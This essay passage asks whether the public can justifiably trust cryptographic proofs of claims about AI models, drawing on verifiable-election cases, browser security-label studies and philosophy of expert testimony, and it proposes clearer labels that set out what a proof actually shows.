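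The government had relied on official tests, seals and secure storage. The court held that these could not replace the citizen's own check. Publishing the source code could not replace it either, because only specialists could evaluate the code. An on-screen message confirming that the machine had registered a vote was also not enough. The court would have accepted a machine that also printed a paper record that the voter could see and others could count later. It left open whether other techniques could meet the requirement and did not order a new election.

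A cryptographic verifier's "accepted" message is much like the screen message that the court rejected. Selene comes closer to meeting the requirement, because voters can read their own votes on the public list and count all the votes by hand. But they need cryptography to tell whether someone has added votes or given two people the same tracking number.

### Whether delegated checking is enough

The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, welcomed the ruling as the end of a "culture of expertism" in which voters depended on other people's assessments. A supporter of cryptographic voting could reply that voters always depend on other people. Hardly anyone watches a paper count, and nobody can watch the counts in thousands of polling stations at once. Most citizens rely on observers, often from rival parties. With a verifiable system, each party could hire its own cryptographer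 to write a verifier and check the entire national count instead of one polling station. The court itself accepted postal voting because it helps more people to vote, even though the public can't fully observe it.

This is a good argument about accuracy. If several rival groups have the skill, access and motive to find errors, their agreement may be better evidence than a citizen's view of one counting table. But a doubtful citizen can join the observers of a paper count after a few minutes of explanation, and can't learn enough cryptography to check a proof before the next election. So few people can do the checking, and they may have learned the same mistakes. The Swiss case supports both sides, because delegated checking found the flaws, but only after Swiss Post let outsiders examine a system that its own specialists had accepted.

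Delegating the checks to experts also doesn't address the court's argument that monitoring elections is a task for all citizens, which would apply even if experts never made mistakes. That argument is much weaker for a company's claim about which model answered a question, because the company isn't exercising power on the public's behalf. So for most claims about AI, the case for delegation depends on whether the experts are competent and independent.

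### Where AI differs from an election

The technical lessons from verifiable elections apply well to AI proofs, because these proofs use the kinds of commitments and hashes that failed in Switzerland. The sampling arithmetic also applies, with customers in place of voters.

A voting system must prevent people from proving how they voted, which is why Selene needs false numbers and the Boston kiosk needs fake credentials. Customers of an AI company can usually show their proofs to anyone, so they would avoid much of the complexity that confused participants in Zollinger and colleagues' study.

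Other differences make AI proofs harder for the public to rely on. Voters know how they voted, so they can recognise a false record without understanding the system, while AI customers don't know what the committed model should have answered. Losing candidates also have a strong reason to look for errors in an election, but no one automatically loses when a developer publishes a false proof. Officials can keep paper ballots for a recount, whereas outsiders can't rerun a closed model to check its work.

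The biggest difference is that an election has one agreed statement to prove, namely that the announced totals correctly count the valid votes. The law defines a valid vote before anyone knows the result, and voters understand the statement without any mathematics. If an election office proved only that it had counted the morning's ballots correctly, it could not pass that count off as the result. An AI developer can often choose which statement to prove, so it has more room to prove something narrow and present it as proof of a broader claim.

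## Whether people can be justified in trusting a proof they cannot understand

People who can't follow a proof can still have good reason to believe what it establishes, if competent people have examined it and would have disclosed any serious flaw. But anyone relying on the proof also needs to know what it establishes. A short label such as "verified" rarely makes that clear, and studies of web browsers suggest that most people misread such labels.

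Suppose a father is choosing a homework chatbot for his daughter, and one app displays the words "Verified: safe model". The label refers to a zero-knowledge proof. He may fail to understand any of these:

- the mathematics, such as why a false claim would almost certainly fail a random check
- the program that checks the proof
- the statement, which in this example is that a model with a certain fingerprint refused 2,970 of 3,000 dangerous requests

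He can leave the mathematics and the program to experts, just as he relies on brakes whose design he has never studied, but he has to decide for himself whether the statement answers his question. If he is worried that the chatbot will teach his daughter false chemistry, a high refusal rate is no help. The statement is also the easiest of the three to explain, since it fits in one sentence and needs no mathematics beyond a percentage.

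### Five premises behind one label

To believe the label because of the proof, the father has to accept five premises:

| Premise | What supports it | Whom he relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The app ran the verifier and displayed the true result | A repeat of the check on another device | The makers of the app and the phone |
| 2. The verifier accepts only valid proofs | Formal verification, for the parts it covers | The people who wrote and reviewed the specification |
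| 3. The cryptographic assumptions hold | Decades of failed attacks, but no proof | Cryptographers |
| 4. The commitment is that of the tested model | A comparison of fingerprints | Whoever linked the fingerprint to the product's name |
| 5. The label matches the statement | Nothing mathematical | Whoever wrote the label |

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each premise has a 98% chance of being true and that the five are independent. The chance that all of them are true is then

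0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.904

or about 90%. If the premises are not independent, the chance lies somewhere between 90% and 98%. The chance of forging a proof by luck may be below 2<sup>−100</sup>, but the father's reasons for believing the label still have up to a one in ten chance of failing somewhere else.

Even if better cryptography made premises 2 and 3 certain, the total would rise only to 94%. The total would fall to 46% if the label had a 50% chance of matching the statement.

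For the label "safe model", the fifth premise is false. A developer can prove a test score, but nobody knows how to prove that a language model is safe, so the proof can't justify the father's belief in this label. The app could instead display "Refused 99% of 3,000 dangerous requests chosen by an outside auditor". That comes much closer to the statement, although the father would have to trust that the auditor is independent. It is less obvious whether he can justifiably believe this narrower claim.

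### How people read security labels

The closest evidence on how the public would read such labels comes from web browsers. For years, browsers displayed a padlock beside the address of any website with an encrypted connection. The padlock meant that outsiders could not easily read or alter data on its way to the site, but the site's owner could still be dishonest. In a 2021 study by Google's Chrome team, only 11% of participants correctly identified what the padlock meant. The team later pointed out that nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, use encrypted connections and so had the padlock too. In 2023 Chrome replaced the padlock with an icon that doesn't suggest safety.

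The 11% were the people who knew the precise meaning. The other 89% did not necessarily all believe the padlock meant the owner could be trusted, but the team reported that people often made this mistake. Reading a proved refusal rate as proof of safety is the same mistake.

People also overlook missing labels. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 bank customers to bank online and removed the signs of a secure connection. Nobody withheld a password because of this. The researchers then removed the picture each customer had chosen to identify the bank's genuine site. Of the 25 participants using their own accounts, 23 still entered their passwords. If the father's app stopped displaying its label after a failed check, he might well not notice.

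An explanation may not help people judge a proof. In a 2007 experiment by Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 27 people classified 12 websites as genuine or fraudulent. Those who had read a help file about the browser's security features were more likely to accept both the genuine sites and the fakes when no phishing warning appeared. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a "learn more" link could make people more confident without improving their judgment.

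### Believing on an expert's word

The father probably can't test the narrower claim himself, but he may know that a university team examined the verifier. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that this kind of knowledge can be enough to justify belief. If B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe something, B has good reasons to believe it too, even if B could never understand A's reasons. Hardwig points out that if this were not so, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what was known.

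Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. Just collecting the data took about 50 physicists perhaps 50 person-years.

Hardwig adds that a chain of experts has to end with someone who has the evidence. A chain meets this condition if the father trusts a consumer magazine, and the magazine trusts a university team that spent a month trying to forge a proof. It would fail if the team had only repeated the developer's press release, but the magazine's article might read exactly the same. Hardwig accepts that a careful layperson can be misled like this and still be rational.

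A layperson can also reasonably refuse to believe an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is dishonest, won't admit a mistake or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. Hardwig thinks these reasons for doubt matter more to outsiders than to other experts, who can test the arguments directly. For example, the father doesn't need to know any cryptography to ask who paid for the review.

According to Hardwig, the father's reasons are evidence about the experts but not about the claim. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that people depend on experts but disagrees with Hardwig on this point. Almassi's view seems more natural here, because if competent reviewers approve sound verifiers more often than flawed ones, their approval is evidence that this verifier is sound.

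Some philosophers have doubted that a computer can take the expert's place. The dispute began with the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 configurations and had a program check each one. Mathematicians accept the theorem, but they still have no proof that a person can read and understand, as Cook notes in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026). The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians therefore know the theorem only through something like an experiment. He adds, in a passage reproduced in the slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*, that uncertainty about the computer and the program limits this knowledge.

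Tyler Burge defends relying on computers. In his general account of trust, which Goldman quotes in *Experts* (2001), people are entitled to accept what others present as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* explains that they can have this entitlement without being able to cite any reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* notes that he later extended this work to computer-aided proof, in a 1998 paper.

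Burge's account suits a mathematician who reads a result from a well-tested program better than it suits the father. He understands the words "safe model", but nobody has proved that the model is safe, and he may not understand the statement that the developer did prove. He also has a reason for doubt that Appel and Haken's readers lacked, because the developer makes money if he believes the label. Tymoczko's point applies to him too, since the first two premises depend on a particular phone and a particular program. His belief can still be reasonable, just as it can be reasonable to believe a thermometer, but he needs evidence that the phone and the program work.

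### Whether a proof needs human scrutiny

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that a proof does little by itself to make people confident in a theorem. Mathematicians gain confidence by explaining the theorem to colleagues, rewriting the proof, generalising it and using it. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem that stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. The paper concluded that formal verification of software was bound to fail, because nobody would read a 20,000-line proof about a program, so nobody would correct it.

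They also imagined a programmer who receives the message "VERIFIED" from an automatic checker. The programmer would know the program met its specification, but not how safe it was or what would happen outside its limits. People who believe a system can't fail tend to remove its other safeguards, which makes the eventual failure worse. De Millo and colleagues call this the Titanic effect. The father would risk this if the label persuaded him to stop looking at his daughter's conversations with the chatbot.

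The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected, in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), that a theorem either follows from its axioms or doesn't, and that a "general election" can't decide which. He also pointed out that the journal had rules for indenting published programs but didn't require anyone to show that they were correct. Lamport was right about truth, but De Millo and colleagues were writing about confidence, which people can have in a false theorem for eleven years.

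Lipton later wrote in *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) that he tended to believe Appel and Haken's proof, though not from first-hand knowledge. His reasons were personal. He knew Appel's son, who had helped with the programming, and he admired Haken's modesty about the credit. Character is some evidence that a proof was done carefully, but much stronger evidence was available by then. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) mentions a proof of the theorem in Coq, a program that, like Lean, checks every step mechanically.

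Such programs have made part of the 1979 argument obsolete. They can check proofs that nobody will ever read, and AI has made formal verification mainstream, as Keles writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). According to Keles, people don't need to review the proofs, but they still need to review the definitions, the model of the machine and the checking program. Older verified systems, such as the compiler CompCert, went through extensive peer review, and other researchers built on them and found bugs in them. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. Reviewers can't examine all of it to the same standard, so the label "formally verified" alone is no longer good evidence that anyone has reviewed the software. Keles would like people to name the properties they verified instead.

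Users once caught many of the remaining errors. *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a set of letters about the paper by De Millo and colleagues, includes one from Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years. He wrote that users notice very quickly when a specification is wrong, because the program doesn't do what they need. The father would get no such warning if the auditor's 3,000 requests left out the kind that his daughter's classmates will try, because the app would seem to work perfectly until one of them tried it.

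### Choosing between experts

If experts disagree about the verifier, the father needs a way to choose between them. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

| Evidence | How the father could use it |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | See whether one expert answers the other's objections, even if he can't judge the answers |
| Agreement among other experts | Find out how many agree, and whether they did their own checks |
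| Credentials and ratings | Look for qualifications and the opinions of others in the field |
| Interests and biases | Ask whether the developer pays the reviewer |
| Track record | Find out whether the reviewer's earlier warnings proved right |

Experts' interests can make a large difference to their conclusions. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors did. The drugs themselves may have differed, but a novice who knew only the sponsor would still have reason to be more cautious about the company-sponsored studies.

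Agreement is useful only to the extent that the experts are independent. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of sound verifiers and 30% of flawed ones. Approval is then three times as likely if the verifier is sound, so if the father starts with even odds, one approval raises his confidence to 75%. By Goldman's analysis, a second approval multiplies the odds by

P(second approves | first approves, sound) / P(second approves | first approves, flawed)

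If the second reviewer works independently, this ratio is also 3, and the father's confidence rises to 90%. If the second reviewer always copies the first, both probabilities are 1, and the father's confidence stays at 75% no matter how many more copied approvals he sees.

The same reasoning applies to people who only run the verifier. Their results help to rule out a fault on one phone, but even a million of them would not rule out a flaw in the verifier itself, as the Swiss election system showed. This is a good reason for experts not to defer to each other. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that judging the evidence for oneself remains an appropriate ideal for people who serve as experts, even if it is a poor one for everybody else.

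Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence. Most people can't calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there that day could see whether the astronomers' prediction was right. Claims about closed models seldom become this easy to check, because the weights stay secret. A developer could promise to publish each model's weights some years after retiring it. Outsiders with enough hardware could then recompute old answers and check whether the proved claims were true. The father could understand the resulting record without any mathematics. But developers might refuse if the old weights were still valuable or could help people do harm.

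### Who has checked, and who would listen

Even if anyone can run the check, it's possible that no one competent has looked for flaws in it. Suppose 1,000 people have the skill to find a certain flaw in a verifier, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of examining it this year. There is a 37% chance that none of them will. If each person who does examine it has a 50% chance of finding the flaw and then an 80% chance of being heard, the flaw has about a 33% chance of becoming public within the year.

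Suppose the developer, or preferably a regulator, pays three independent teams to examine the verifier. If each team has the same chance as before of finding the flaw and being heard, the probability that the flaw is exposed rises to 78%. Three teams paid to look are therefore more likely to expose it than 1,000 people who could look but might not. The gaps in the Lean proofs for SP1 Hypercube, for instance, went unreported for months even though the proofs were public.

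Kroll and colleagues propose using cryptographic proofs of automated decisions to combine public checks with expert oversight. They apply the idea to the American Diversity Visa Lottery, which allocates a limited number of visas at random. The government would commit to its selection program before it knew who the applicants were, and would use random numbers that no interested party could control. It could then prove that it had applied the same rule to every applicant without publishing private data. Applicants could check their own results, while experts inside and outside government oversaw the whole system. Publishing the source code would achieve less, because it would not show that officials had used that code.

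Kroll and colleagues call this property procedural regularity, and say that it doesn't make the rule good. They also expect courts to demand evidence that the cryptographic tools are reliable. American courts took years to accept DNA evidence in the 1980s and 1990s. Kroll and colleagues suggest letting several experts test automated systems, so that each side in a case can challenge the other's findings. Someone who discovers a problem also needs an affordable way to complain, and Wexler (2023) observes that lawsuits after the event can be too expensive for the people who need them most.

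A review also goes out of date when the software changes. Supporters often describe the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies as "trustless". *Blockchain as a confidence machine* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2020) argues that users of these ledgers gain confidence in a mechanism but still have to trust the people who govern and maintain it. The father's app might update overnight to a version the university team has not reviewed. Whoever approved the update could then change what the green tick means without breaking any cryptography. Reviewers who read a public log of versions, like Apple's, could notice the change.

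### What the father may reasonably believe

Even if the father can't follow any of the mathematics, the proof gives him better grounds for trust than the developer's word alone. To deceive him, a dishonest developer would have to mislead the independent reviewers or exploit a flaw they had missed.

The public can also judge a dispute about a verifier more easily than most disputes between experts, because a critic can settle it by making the verifier accept a proof of something obviously false. Patients may have no good way to tell which of two disagreeing doctors is right. Keles makes a similar point about testing, which produces a bug report that a person can understand and check. When Trail of Bits got Lean to accept a one-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, people could see that something was wrong without understanding how Lean works. One capable outsider can therefore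 refute a panel of experts, and the father could recognise that this had happened.

But this protects him only against flaws that somebody reveals. There is also a political objection, which applies even if the experts are right. In the 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that the goal should be well-placed trust rather than simply more trust. To place trust well, people need evidence they can assess and a chance to ask questions, and a green tick gives the father neither. In *Authority*, Willard (1990) accepts that deferring to experts is usually rational but warns that it closes off debate.

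*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a system in which the public could verify that a government had followed its own rules for access to private data, even if the rules were secret. Even if such a proof were sound, citizens could not discuss whether the rules were fair, because they would not know what the rules were. The German court's demand that citizens be able to check elections for themselves reflects a similar concern.

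Lessons in cryptography for everyone would not be a realistic answer. Willard also rejects the idea that each person should master every complex field, and nobody has time to do so. It is more practical to give people evidence about the experts and a statement they can understand. The father's app could display something like this:

- **Result:** this model refused 2,970 of 3,000 dangerous requests.
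- **Who chose the requests:** an outside auditor, after the developer had committed to the model.
- **Who checked the verifier:** two independent teams, with the dates, the versions they examined and who paid them.
- **What the test left out:** long conversations, languages other than English, and the accuracy of the answers.

If those entries were true and he had reason to trust their source, the father would be justified in believing the first line, even though he could not follow the proof. He would also see that the line doesn't show whether the chatbot is good at chemistry. But the padlock studies suggest that many parents would never open that page, so consumer protection authorities would still need to stop companies from writing "safe" above it.
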